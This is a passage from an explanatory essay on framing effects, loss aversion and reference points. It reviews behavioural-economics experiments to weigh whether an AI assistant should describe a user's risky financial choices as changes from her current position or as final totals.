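The Cornell students had nothing at stake, but Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants according to their choices among gambles with prizes of up to $30. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which of six rules of rational choice they wanted to follow. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For each rule, participants could either let it determine a later choice or make that choice themselves.

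About 85% of participants adopted each rule. To check whether people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 10% adopted those. Participants then made choices designed to tempt them into breaking the original rules. People who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

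Finally, participants saw each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it and could change either. In 47% of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict alone, even though resolving it took only a few clicks. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the original data and found that people corrected violations of the real rules more often than violations of the opposite rules for only two of the six rules. These were the rule about A, B and C, and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change which of the first two a person prefers. For the other four, the evidence was too weak to tell, in some cases perhaps because very few people had adopted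 the opposite rule, which left little to compare.

The same team then tested the rule about adding a third option on 451 people online. People who adopted the rule corrected 21% of their violations of it, compared with 7% for those who adopted the opposite rule. The difference held up, but the correction rate for the real rule had been about 71% in the original laboratory data. In the online test, 51% of participants adopted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Some people online were probably not paying much attention, and many users of an assistant won't be either.

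Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original design made the rules look better than they are. Any sensible rule seems attractive next to an absurd opposite, and participants could not revise their choices under rules they had not adopted. Herweg and colleagues therefore dropped the opposite rules, called the real ones "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit every choice. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant fixed it and endorsed the rule in the end, and as intentional if she kept her choices and did not endorse the rule.

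Depending on the rule, about 40% to just over 80% of participants adopted it at the outset. Of the violations the researchers could clearly classify, roughly 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They could classify about half of the participants individually. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 52% broke at least one on purpose.

Wanting to avoid regret gave people a reason to break these rules on purpose. In one of the gambles, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100. Option A gives a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. Option B gives the same 20% chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9. Judged by those chances, A is better. But for 20 of the 100 numbers, A pays nothing and B pays €30, so someone who picks A could see that they missed a €30 prize. In an earlier experiment with prizes a third as large, 42% of 90 people chose the equivalent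 of B. Herweg and colleagues found significantly more intentional violations than mistakes for three of their four rules, but not for the rule that B breaks.

The regret in that example and the persistent conflict among the Cornell students both involve a comparison with what the person could have had. That makes forgone outcomes the best-supported candidate so far for a reference point that some people keep on purpose. The evidence is still thin, because the students' behavior didn't follow a simple pattern and Herweg and colleagues chose gambles that were likely to provoke regret.

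These findings don't settle how people would respond to a change in wording from "saved" to "die". Nobody could lose money in the two laboratory experiments, and the rules concerned relationships between gambles, not the wording of a single outcome. The results do show how much the procedure matters. A researcher who presents a rule and then points out violations finds many mistakes, while one who gives people a fair chance to defend their choices hears many reasons for them. There is a similar dispute over whether loss aversion is a mistake, and it matters most for a default that shows changes from what the user has now.

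### Judging a frame when people disagree with themselves

Economists have long treated choices as evidence of what is good for the chooser, but that evidence conflicts when a person's choice between the same options changes with the frame. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed treating a person as better off with one option than another only if she never picks the second when the first is available, in any frame that counts. When her choices conflict, they don't rank the options.

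This approach avoids guessing what people really want, but it can leave a lot undecided. It can't rank the two options for someone who prefers the sure option when Maya's offer is described in terms of gains and the gamble when it is described in terms of totals. To rank them, the analyst has to discard one frame for a reason that doesn't depend on which choice the analyst approves of. Evidence that people misunderstand the options in that frame would be a good reason. Bernheim's later version of the theory defers to choices people make with a good grasp of the information. A comprehension quiz could therefore help decide which frames should count, as well as which are clear enough to use.

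Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from the people whose choices don't depend on the frame. If someone would choose the same option under every wording, that choice is a reasonable guide to what she prefers. These people are hard to identify when each participant has seen only one wording, but Goldin and Reck show that some plausible assumptions make this possible for groups.

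The disease problem shows how such a calculation works. Suppose the "saved" wording pushes some people toward the sure option and nobody away from it. Then the 22% who chose the sure option under the "die" wording would have chosen it under both, and the 28% who gambled under the "saved" wording would have gambled under both. The remaining 50% would switch with the wording. Among people who would choose the same option under both wordings, 44% (22 out of 50) prefer the sure option.

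The same calculation gives a different result for Tversky and Kahneman's choice problem, in which people either end up $400 richer for certain or take an even chance of $500 or $300. Under either wording, 36% would take the sure amount and 28% would gamble, while the other 36% would switch, so 56% of those who would choose consistently prefer the sure amount. A developer could use figures like these to look for the default that leads most people to the option that consistent people prefer.

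But a default affects the people whose choices change with the frame, and the calculation doesn't directly measure their preferences. In the disease problem, the share of everyone who prefers the sure option could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. To narrow that range, Goldin and Reck need to know how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to frames. People who have thought about a decision before may be both harder to sway and more inclined toward one of the options, in which case the consistent group is a poor guide to the rest. Similarly, in Goldin and Reck's data on pension plans that enroll workers automatically, the workers who stay wherever the employer puts them may want something different from those who act.

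All of this assumes that people who switch have a preference that the frame hides. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged that assumption in 2016. They argued that much of behavioral economics treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a layer of psychology that distorts its choices, so that removing the distortions would reveal the agent's true preferences. They saw no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. Someone with perfect memory, attention and self-control might still want different things in different settings, and she could not work out by logic alone which of those wants was mistaken.

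If they are right, a reconsideration experiment may create the preferences that researchers believe they are finding. Some of the Cornell results fit this reading. More than a third of the students who revised a conflict said the questions had changed what they wanted. However, the students' final answers agreed across sessions slightly more often than their first answers did, which is hard to explain if each session produced new preferences at random. But a stable habit learned in the first session could produce the same result.

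Daniel Hausman replied that economists can talk about purified preferences without believing in a hidden agent. According to Benjamin and colleagues, he thinks these preferences describe a real person's deepest priorities, and she can accept or reject the description. He agreed that the idea is of little use if nobody can learn about these preferences from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as a way to learn about them.

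Hausman's version suits an assistant better than the search for a hidden agent does, because it doesn't require Maya to have had a true preference before she asked. She needs to be able to look at different descriptions of her offer, reach a decision and stand by it later. The assistant still influences that process by choosing which descriptions she sees and in what order, and letting her choose instead raises the same problem again. But she can at least reject the resulting account of her preferences.

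The people who reread the disease problem are the hard case for Hausman. They would affirm one account of what matters to them when the wording is about lives saved and the opposite account when it is about deaths, and would agree that the two should match. No default can pass or fail the test of reflective match for them, because they have no settled choice to compare it with. A developer would have to use the other four tests to choose a frame for them.

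## Should outcomes be shown as changes from what the user has now?

Based on those four tests alone, a developer might well start with the status-quo baseline, which describes each outcome as a change from what the user has now. It needs few facts about the user, and people find it easy to follow. But it also shows users possible losses, which they may weigh too heavily, so the case for it depends largely on whether users overweight losses.

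### Working out a change

With this baseline, an assistant reports how much each outcome would change the user's present position, along with its probability. Maya's broker has already described her options this way, as $500 for certain or an even chance of gaining $4,000 or losing $2,000. The assistant doesn't need to know her balance, because the changes are the same whatever it is.

Suppose Maya counts losses double. A 50% chance of gaining $4,000 is worth 2,000 to her. The $2,000 loss counts as 4,000, so a 50% chance of it is worth −2,000, and the gamble as a whole is worth 0. She values the sure option at 500, so she declines the gamble even though it pays $1,000 on average. Her certainty equivalent for the gamble, the sure amount she would find exactly as good, is zero, so she would prefer even a sure $1 to the gamble.

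The answer depends on how much extra weight she gives to losses. If a loss counts λ times as much as a gain, the gamble is worth 2,000 − 1,000λ, so people prefer it to the $500 only if their λ is below 1.5.

Describing outcomes as changes from what the user has now won't make every user cautious. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 people in all and real incentives. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they would accept gambles that included a possible loss and lost money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70 to 90% of participants were loss averse.

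### Where is "now"?

Maya's offer is an easy case because her savings don't change until she decides. But the economist Cheung writes that the reference point in general "remains a poorly defined concept," and the status quo is often no clearer than the alternatives.

Showing outcomes as changes from what the user has now can cause trouble after a recent loss, because the user, like the bettor who was down $140, may still be comparing outcomes with what they had before it. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, which repeated several well-known experiments, found that people considered a $9 loss less upsetting after an earlier gain and more upsetting after earlier losses. Two users with the same balance can therefore react differently to being told "you could lose $9."

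The choice is harder still when the user owns shares that have fallen in value. Suppose Maya paid $3,000 for shares now worth $2,000, and that if she keeps them they have an even chance of recovering to $3,000 or falling to $1,200. Relative to today's price, keeping them means gaining $1,000 or losing $800. If losses count double, that is worth 500 − 800 = −300, compared with 0 for selling, so she should sell. Relative to what she paid, selling means losing $1,000, which counts as −2,000. Keeping the shares means losing nothing or losing $1,800, which averages −1,800 with losses doubled, so she should keep them.

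In a worsening illness, the status quo could mean the patient's health today or her expected health if she does nothing. For example, a patient can walk 1,000 meters without stopping, and her doctors expect that to fall to 500 within a year. A treatment offers an even chance of 800 or 300. Measured from today, every outcome is a loss. She would lose 500 meters by doing nothing and an average of 450 with the treatment, so she should have the treatment. Measured from the expected decline, the treatment offers an even chance of gaining 300 meters or losing 200. If losses count double, the average is (300 − 400) / 2 = −50, so she should refuse it.

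The doubling rule may also be wrong for someone in her position. Mellers and Yin (2023) report in *Reference Point Theory* that, in three studies, people's feelings about their reference point helped predict their risky choices. People who felt good about it were often loss averse, while those who felt bad about it often sought gains.

A developer could set rules for these cases. The assistant could value shares at today's price, since that is what the user could get for them now. For a treatment, it could state the patient's present health and compare the treatment with the likely course of the illness without it. Both rules seem sensible, though the developer would again be choosing for the user.

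Companies can also change what counts as "now". A broker that wanted Maya to gamble could first collect a refundable $2,000 deposit. Her account would then show $38,000, and an assistant that read only the balance would describe the gamble as a chance of gaining either $6,000 or nothing. To prevent this, the assistant would have to count the deposit as part of what she has.

### Why it is a reasonable place to start

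People seem to judge modest changes relative to what they have now. In *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, Merkle (2020) analyzed surveys of 617 clients of a large British brokerage, taken every three months between 2008 and 2010. Investors estimated their portfolio's percentage return over the next quarter and rated how good or bad that return would be. Merkle tested every whole-number return from −5% to +5% as the reference point. Zero fitted the ratings best and gave the sharpest difference between ratings of losses and gains.

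The fit was only slightly worse at nearby reference points, and quarterly interest rates and inflation both averaged under 1%, so Merkle couldn't tell whether investors were comparing their returns with zero or with a savings account. Still, zero is a good guess at the reference point for an investor thinking about the next three months.

The status-quo baseline also makes a possible harm explicit. A user who reads "you could lose $2,000" knows that she might end up with less than she has today, which she needs to know if her rent is due next week. With the worst-case wording, "at least $38,000 either way," she has to remember her balance and subtract to see the possible loss.

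Finally, the assistant can usually compute a change from the question alone, without asking about total wealth, other debts or what the user was hoping for. A user may not want to share any of that to get help with a $500 decision.

### The cost of many small refusals

Showing outcomes as changes from what the user has now turns almost every risky choice into one with a possible loss, however small. Take an even chance of gaining $30 or losing $20. A user who counts losses double values it at −5 and declines, giving up $5 on average. If she asks the assistant about 100 such offers in a year, she gives up about $500. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that concern for total wealth can't explain refusals like these without implying absurd caution about large sums.

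Small losses may not provoke this much caution. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, describes five studies by Zeif and Yechiam with 2,001 participants. When the researchers presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, they found no loss aversion for small amounts, though they did replicate an earlier team's result using that team's method. Some of the loss aversion people show over a few dollars may therefore come from how researchers present the choices.

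In Merkle's data, investors with safer portfolios weighted expected losses about 3 times as heavily as expected gains, compared with about 2 times for investors with riskier portfolios, although this difference could be due to chance.

If people turn down these gambles to avoid a loss that would really hurt, the assistant serves them well by mentioning it, but if they are overreacting, it helps them make a mistake. A developer therefore can't judge the frame without deciding whether to respect loss aversion as a preference or correct it as an error.

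### What changes if loss aversion is a mistake

In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) work out which conclusions depend on whether loss aversion is treated as a preference or a bias. They separate the value of an outcome itself from the extra feeling of comparing it with a reference point. If loss aversion is a preference, both count toward a person's welfare. If it is a bias, only the outcome counts, although the comparison still affects what they do.

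Moving the reference point can change how the same outcome feels (a direct effect) and what the person does (a behavioral effect). Under the preference view, the direct effect is what matters, because the person was already choosing what was best for her and a small shift in her behavior makes her almost no worse off. Under the bias view, her feelings about the comparison don't count, and what matters is whether she now makes a better choice.

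Reck and Seibold's example is retirement in Germany. Workers born in 1946 had a normal retirement age of 65, and an unusually large number retired at exactly that age. They infer that these workers use 65 as a reference point and experience work beyond it as a loss of leisure. They then simulate two reforms that would each delay retirement by about four and a half months on average. One raises the normal retirement age to 66, and the other raises the pension bonus for each year of delay from 6% to 10.44%.

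The figures below, in euros per worker, come from Reck and Seibold's supplemental appendix and, for the bonus, from their slides (2025) on the paper.

| Simulated reform and who is counted | If loss aversion is a mistake | If it is a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Normal age of 66, workers and public finances together | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Normal age of 66, workers alone, pensions not cut | +1,280 | +2,391 |
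| Normal age of 66, workers alone, pensions cut to match | −2,379 | −1,268 |
| Larger bonus, workers and public finances together | about +8,200 | about −500 |

Raising the normal retirement age from 65 to 66 makes workers better off whether they retire early by mistake or because they really do hate losing leisure. In the first case, the new age moves them closer to what is good for them. In the second, the extra months of work hurt, but every worker now compares her retirement age with 66 instead of 65, and the smaller sense of loss more than makes up for it.

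The bonus is different because it doesn't change the reference point. Paying people to stay is useful if they were about to leave too early, but if they were leaving at the right time, it mostly pays them to do something they dislike.

The result for the normal age holds only for modest increases, and most of the benefit goes to public finances. In the version closer to real reforms, which cuts pensions to match, the average worker loses on either judgment. This matters because an assistant is supposed to serve the person asking. The estimate also shrinks if workers dislike falling short on spending as well as on leisure. The total is then still positive, at €7,630 or €2,713, but would turn negative if the dislike were strong enough.

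In a simple model of loss aversion, a lower reference point is never worse for the person, because it shrinks her losses. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2022) included that result in the summary of an early draft. An assistant that followed it would describe Maya's options as changes from her worst case. The published summary instead emphasizes that the direction of the effect depends on the exact form of people's gains and losses, and that under some forms a higher reference point is better.

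Another reason not to apply the simple result to Maya is that a normal retirement age is a public fact that workers live with for years. If an assistant writes "you will have at least $38,000 either way," and she gambles and loses, she will probably still see $2,000 missing from her account the next morning. The wording would have changed her decision without changing how the loss feels. If loss aversion is a real preference, that is the worst combination for her, and a frame that mentioned the loss would have been better.

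If loss aversion is a mistake, the worst-case wording helped her, because the gamble pays $500 more on average than the sure offer. Reck and Seibold can't settle whether it is a mistake for gambles, because their model contains no risk, and they list uncertainty among their open questions. Their main theoretical result also leaves out the bend in the value curve that explains people's choices in the disease problem.

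### Do losses feel as bad as people expect?

One way to test whether loss aversion is a mistake is to compare how bad people expect a loss to feel with how bad it does feel. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) did this with small bets in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*. In their second experiment, 51 students received $5, then faced a coin toss to win another $5 or lose $3. Most people refuse this bet when they have the choice, and in a separate group of 21, 16 were unwilling to risk losing $3.

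The students predicted how they would feel after winning and after losing, and they expected the $3 loss to affect them more than the $5 gain. After the toss, the losers felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later. The winners felt about as happy as they had expected.

Some of the students also reported their thoughts. Before the toss, about 63% of those who went on to lose predicted that they would feel disappointed, but only 29% mentioned disappointment afterward. While 42% had predicted that they would think about the $2 they still had, 75% said they did. They were now comparing their money with the $0 they had arrived with, not the $5 they held before the toss, which turned a $3 loss into a $2 gain. An assistant using the status-quo baseline would have described losing the toss as a $3 loss, measured from the $5 that they would soon stop using as their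 reference point.

The stakes were tiny and the experimenters supplied the money, so that consolation was easy to find. The samples were also small. Only about 25 people actually played in the first experiment, where the computer left them $4 up or $4 down, so it could have missed a real difference between winners and losers. Kermer and colleagues accept that large losses may hurt more than equal gains please, but they argue that people will still overestimate the hurt.

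Merkle studied investors who had their own money at stake during a financial crisis. They rated both the returns they expected and the returns they had just had. Expected losses counted about 2.2 times as much as expected gains, but experienced losses counted only about 1.2 times as much as experienced gains, which was not statistically different from equal weighting. If losses count 2.2 times as much as gains, Maya's gamble is worth −200 and she should take the $500, but if they count 1.2 times as much, it is worth 800 and she should gamble.

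The 2.2 estimate is uncertain because only 173 of 2,108 forecasts were negative, and the few pessimists who made them may have been unusually loss averse. Merkle also had to compare groups of investors because the survey couldn't measure each person's loss aversion. The participants were mostly men with years of experience, and only 3% of those invited took part. Among investors who got all four questions on a financial quiz right, expected losses counted about 1.3 times as much as gains and experienced losses about 1.0 times, so these investors only slightly overestimated the effect of losses. The gap was large only among investors who missed at least one question.

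Other evidence suggests that misprediction is only part of the explanation. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, asked 56 people in London to rate how they expected to feel, or did feel, about winning and losing between £0.20 and £12. In both sets of ratings, feelings about losses were no more intense than feelings about gains. But when the same people chose between gambles, their feelings about losses influenced the choice more than their feelings about gains did. On this account, people give the hurt of a loss more weight when deciding, even though they don't expect to feel it more intensely. It is much harder to say whether that extra weight is an error.

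In a review of this research, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) also report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse their choices are.

### Dread and memory

A risk can affect how someone feels before the outcome as well as after it, because waiting for the result can be unpleasant whatever happens. A study in *Cognitive Science* followed nearly 14,000 people in British household surveys from 1991 to 2024. According to Discover Magazine's *Anticipating Loss Feels 6 Times Stronger Than Anticipating Gain, Shaping Decision-Making*, expecting to be worse off in the coming year lowered people's well-being more than six times as much as expecting to be better off raised it.

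The researchers call this dread aversion and distinguish it from loss aversion, according to PsyPost's *The psychology behind why we pay to avoid uncertainty*. If dread is itself harmful, someone who turns down a gamble to avoid a year of worry may not be making a mistake, even if the loss would have been easy to bear. This argument is much weaker for a bet that is settled tomorrow.

The same surveys conflict with Merkle on how people feel after a gain or loss. Scientific Frontline's *New research reveals how dread shapes decision-making* (2026) reports that realized losses affected people about twice as much as equivalent gains. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* cites similar findings by Boyce and colleagues for changes in income. Both results could be right, because a fall in income can mean a missed rent payment, while a bad quarter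 for a share portfolio may not affect an investor's daily life. People who expect their finances to get worse often have other troubles, which may account for part of the effect of dread.

Earlier losses may make a new one feel worse, since a $9 loss upsets people more after other losses. Yet after a losing quarter, the investors Merkle studied weighted expected losses only about 1.6 times as heavily as gains, compared with 3.7 times after a quarter without a loss. They seemed to have learned that losing was bearable, but the effect disappeared for losses more than two quarters old.

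If the error lies in the forecast, an assistant could correct the forecast and still show the loss. It could tell Maya that she might lose $2,000, and that people often get over losses they can afford sooner than they expect. Kermer and colleagues didn't test whether such a message works. They do give reasons to doubt that people will learn this from experience alone, since people often fail to notice that they have been through something similar, or misremember how they felt. The message would also be wrong for a user who couldn't afford the loss. To know whether Maya could, the assistant would need the $40,000 that this baseline allowed it to ignore.

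## Should outcomes be shown as final states?

A final-state frame includes that $40,000 in every answer by telling Maya the total she would have after each outcome. In principle, this solves the framing problem, because everyone with the same choice gets the same description, however they worded the question. But users may supply their own reference point, and the assistant may not know the total.

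### Advice for business students

Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to judge every option by its average outcome. This has some appeal when the outcomes are lives, but theorists have considered it inadequate for money since at least Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 essay. Under this rule, Maya would stake her entire savings on a coin toss with slightly favorable odds.

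The other way is to convert all equivalent versions of a problem into one standard form before choosing. In 1959 Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School told students to do this by considering each decision in terms of total assets. All four wordings of Maya's offer then become $40,500 for certain or an even chance of $44,000 or $38,000.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the advice to think in totals is "easier to give than to follow". They thought people naturally do so only when ruin is possible. A true total also has to combine all the decisions a person faces at the time, and people struggle to combine even two simple ones. In health and safety, it often isn't clear what the total would be.

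An assistant could calculate the final totals if it had the facts. But the user still has to read them, and people often don't think in totals even when they have the numbers. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about being $300 or $500 richer, respondents could have worked out the totals with simple arithmetic, but evidently most didn't.

### What the totals imply for Maya

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less the more a person has. Under logarithmic utility, a common version of this idea, equal percentage changes in wealth count equally, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. The certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the square root of the product of its two possible totals. For Maya, that is √(44,000 × 38,000), or about $40,890. This is $390 more than the sure $40,500, so she should gamble.

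Maya's best choice depends on how quickly extra money loses its value for her. Economists measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Above about 4.6, she should take the sure offer. At 6, for example, the gamble's certainty equivalent is about $40,360. Maya therefore can't decide from the totals alone, and an assistant that did the calculation for her would have to pick a coefficient.

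If the assistant displays only the totals, Maya can still subtract the $40,000 she knows she has and get back the gains and losses. If she counts losses double, she then refuses the gamble as before.

### What small refusals would mean

If Maya thought only in totals, she would accept almost every small gamble with a positive average payoff. An even chance of gaining $30 or losing $20 would leave her with $40,030 or $39,980. Under logarithmic utility, the risk lowers the value of that gamble by less than one cent.

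Most people don't choose as if they were comparing final levels of wealth, even when they can't lose anything. Kahneman and Tversky report that a large majority prefer a sure $800 to an 85% chance of $1,000. Someone with $40,000 and logarithmic utility would value that gamble at about $848 and choose it over the sure $800.

In 2000 Matthew Rabin showed that no other curve of this kind fixes the problem. He considered someone who values only her total wealth, for whom extra money matters less as she gets richer, and who at any level of wealth would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110.

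If her last $100 is worth one unit to her, the next $110 is worth at most one unit, because she refuses the bet. Later dollars are worth less, so the final $100 of that $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. She would refuse the bet again if she were $110 richer, so the following $110 is also worth at most 10/11 of a unit. This upper limit shrinks by the same proportion with each further $110, and 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ... never adds up to more than 11, so no prize, however large, can be worth more than 11 units to her.

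Losses get worse as they accumulate. The first $100 she loses lowers her utility by one unit, the second by at least one, the third by at least 1.1 and the tenth by at least 2. Losing $1,000 lowers it by at least 14 units, so she should refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion dollars.

Almost nobody would refuse that bet, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Rabin concluded that people don't value small gambles by total wealth, and he thought loss aversion was the most direct explanation for their caution. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to many alternatives to standard expected utility theory. The proof relies on an assumption about how people treat risks they already have, which some economists find implausible.

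Critics have also questioned the assumption that Maya would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. She might refuse it with $40,000 and accept it with $400,000. Rabin's partial answer was that the refusals don't have to continue at every level. Someone who turns down the $100 bet only while she has less than $300,000 should still, at $290,000, refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

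Other economists reply that expected utility theory never required outcomes to be totals and can be applied to income instead. That may save the theory, but it doesn't support showing outcomes as final states, because income is a change from some starting level.

People can also refuse small bets for ordinary reasons. In a discussion of *Rabin's Paradox* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter describes a student with $300 to last the month, for whom losing $100 might hurt more than gaining $110 would help. Another commenter suspects that a stranger who offers such a good bet will pay with a check that bounces. An assistant couldn't infer either reason from Maya's total savings.

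Rabin's argument shows that people's caution over small stakes usually doesn't come from concern about their total wealth, but it doesn't show that the caution is foolish. If a final-state frame got users to think in terms of total wealth, they would accept nearly every small gamble that pays on average. Whether that would be good for them depends on why they had been refusing and, if the reason was loss aversion, on whether loss aversion is a mistake.

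### Savers who built their own outcomes

The distribution builder is the best-known attempt to let people choose among final states. Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe developed a version of it in *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products* (2008) so that savers could choose the retirement they wanted without first choosing funds.

The screen shows rows for retirement income, from 0% to 200% of what the saver earned before retiring. She drags 100 markers, each with a picture of a person, onto the rows. One marker represents her, but she doesn't know which. If she puts 11 markers below 75% and 70 above it, she has an 11 in 100 chance of ending up below 75% and a 70 in 100 chance of being above it.

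She can't put every marker at the top because each arrangement has a price, based on what it would cost to buy in financial markets. If she accepts some chance of a poor result, she has more money for better ones. When she submits her arrangement, the markers vanish one by one until only hers is left.

Showing outcomes as final states may be necessary because people seem to have little idea what their investments will lead to. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Benartzi and Thaler that projected savers' retirement wealth from their own portfolios. Only 20% preferred their own projection to the typical plan member's.

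Goldstein and colleagues tested the builder on 152 Americans who had been saving for retirement for 5 to 30 years. The savers' choices were fairly stable. The risk tolerances implied by two arrangements a saver made one after the other had a correlation of 0.70. After a year the correlation was 0.43, or 0.58 among people with at least $25,000 saved.

A reference point also reappeared at 75% of earlier income. The researchers had told savers this was a typical goal and highlighted its row, and savers could also get this income without taking any risk. That row held more markers than any other in 55% of the arrangements. In a related experiment, where the risk-free income was 60% and the recommended goal was still 75%, the markers bunched at both levels.

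From how savers arranged their markers, the researchers estimated that the typical saver weighted losses below 75% about 1.8 times as heavily as gains above it. That is close to the usual estimate of two, although many savers showed little loss aversion. These estimates are rough, since a saver who puts most of her markers at 75% may simply want a predictable income.

Every version of the experiment highlighted a goal, so it can't show what savers would have done without one. It does suggest that any figure near a set of totals can become the reference point. If an assistant tells Maya that people her age typically have $43,000 saved, she may see $44,000 as a success and $40,500 as falling short.

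The estimated coefficient of relative risk aversion for the typical saver was 6.1. If Maya's coefficient were that high and the $40,000 were all she had, she should refuse the gamble even if she considered only her total wealth.

### Nine descriptions of the same funds

Showing totals doesn't settle how to describe the risk. *Investment Risk Framing and Individual Preference Consistency* (Bateman, Ebling and colleagues, 2010, preliminary draft) compared nine descriptions similar to those that pension funds use. About 1,200 Australians with retirement accounts said which of three options they would be most likely and least likely to choose: a bank account paying 2% a year above inflation, a growth fund averaging 4.5%, or an even mix of the two.

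Average returns stayed the same throughout, but the growth fund's returns varied by one of four amounts. Each person saw three descriptions at each of these four levels of risk, and so made 12 choices.

The researchers used two checks for consistency. If extra wealth matters less to someone as she gets richer, the mix is worth more to her than the average of the other two options, so she shouldn't rank it last. She also shouldn't move toward the growth fund when it becomes riskier but its average return doesn't rise. The percentages below come from the counts in the draft.

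| How the description put the risk | Ranked the mix last | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 chance of a return within a range | 15% | 65% |
| 1 in 10 chance of a return outside a range | 18% | 69% |
| Graph of the range | 15% | 68% |
| 1 in 20 chance of a return above a high figure | 13% | 65% |
| 1 in 20 chance of a return below a low figure | 15% | 74% |
| Years in 20 with a positive return | 31% | 53% |
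| Years in 20 with a negative return | 25% | 57% |
| Years in 20 with a return above the bank account's | 20% | 63% |
| Years in 20 with a return below the bank account's | 24% | 60% |

People were least consistent when the description counted good or bad years. Australia's pension regulator had recently recommended one such description, the expected number of negative years in 20. Of the people who saw the three range descriptions, 51% passed both checks every time, compared with 34% of those who saw the counts of positive and negative years plus the graph.

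The description of an unusually low return scored best, but the score is misleading because someone frightened into choosing the bank account every time can easily pass both checks. Half of the first choices under that description went to the bank account, compared with 16% when the same people read about an unusually high return.

The published version, *Risk Presentation and Portfolio Choice* (Bateman, Eckert and colleagues, 2016), reports violations in about 25% of choices and again finds more of them when the description counts returns above or below a threshold. *Risk Information and Retirement Investment Choices Under Prospect Theory* (Bateman, Lai and Stevens) compares the same kinds of description without assuming that people value total wealth. It favors descriptions based on probability tails, meaning the chances of unusually high or low returns. The best description may therefore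 depend partly on which theory of choice the researcher assumes.

The description of a fund's risk often mattered more than the risk itself. *Financial competence, risk presentation and retirement portfolio preferences* (Bateman, Eckert and colleagues, 2011) estimated the choices of a typical respondent. When the text gave a range of returns, more than doubling the variability of the growth fund's returns lowered the chance of choosing it by 6 percentage points. Replacing the text with a graph of the same range raised that chance by 11 points. People with weaker number skills were more easily swayed.

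All nine descriptions gave yearly returns, which are changes, and none showed the savings a person would have at retirement. Four measured returns against zero or the bank rate, and people broke the rule about the mix most often under three of those four. Naming a reference point may have caused the inconsistency, but so may missing information, because those descriptions also said how often returns would be good or bad without saying how good or bad. The results support giving Maya the full range of her outcomes, $38,000 to $44,000, more strongly than they support using totals.

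### Which total?

Maya has $40,000 in the bank, but her financial position also depends on what she owes, what she will earn and any pension she will receive. The table uses logarithmic utility and adds two invented details to her story.

| What the assistant counts | Sure offer | Gamble | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | $40,500 | $44,000 or $38,000 | $40,890 | Gamble |
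| Savings minus a $33,000 student loan | $7,500 | $11,000 or $5,000 | $7,416 | Sure offer |
| Savings plus $600,000 in future earnings and pension | $640,500 | $644,000 or $638,000 | $640,993 | Gamble |

The sure offer is the better choice when her total is below $8,250. An assistant that didn't know about the loan would tell her that the worst result was $38,000, when she could be $2,000 closer to having nothing. But if she also has a secure job, treating her as someone with $7,000 would make her seem much more vulnerable than she is.

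Dependants are even harder to include. If Maya supports a parent, the same $38,000 has to cover more people, but her obligation may not appear on any statement. The assistant would need to know roughly how much support she gives and for how long.

Researchers face the same difficulty. Bateman and colleagues estimated that choosing the wrong account costs a saver with ordinary risk aversion 3% to 44% of the value of her retirement wealth. They left out the means-tested public pension, which would soften the worst outcomes, and warned that differences in work history and other wealth make individual losses very hard to measure. An assistant that ignored such a pension could scare a user away from a risk she could afford.

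Users may not want to share all of this, so the assistant could use only a total the user has mentioned and write "your savings account would hold $38,000". That is honest and easy to compute, but it isn't Schlaifer's canonical representation, because two users with the same balance would get the same answer even if one of them owed $33,000.

A final-state frame is harder to manipulate than a count of gains and losses. If a broker held a $2,000 deposit of Maya's, that money would still be part of her total. But the broker could choose what else to include. Adding her pension and future earnings would make a possible $2,000 loss look tiny, as a move from $640,000 to $638,000, although the loss would leave her with the same amount for rent however it was presented.

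Totals are most useful when the stakes are large enough to change how someone lives, which fits Kahneman and Tversky's exception for possible ruin. For example, a user in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark might put $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The assistant should probably show that $12,000 would be left if the startup failed. The user could then check whether that would cover an emergency, which they couldn't do from "you could lose $8,000" alone.

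### Totals in medicine

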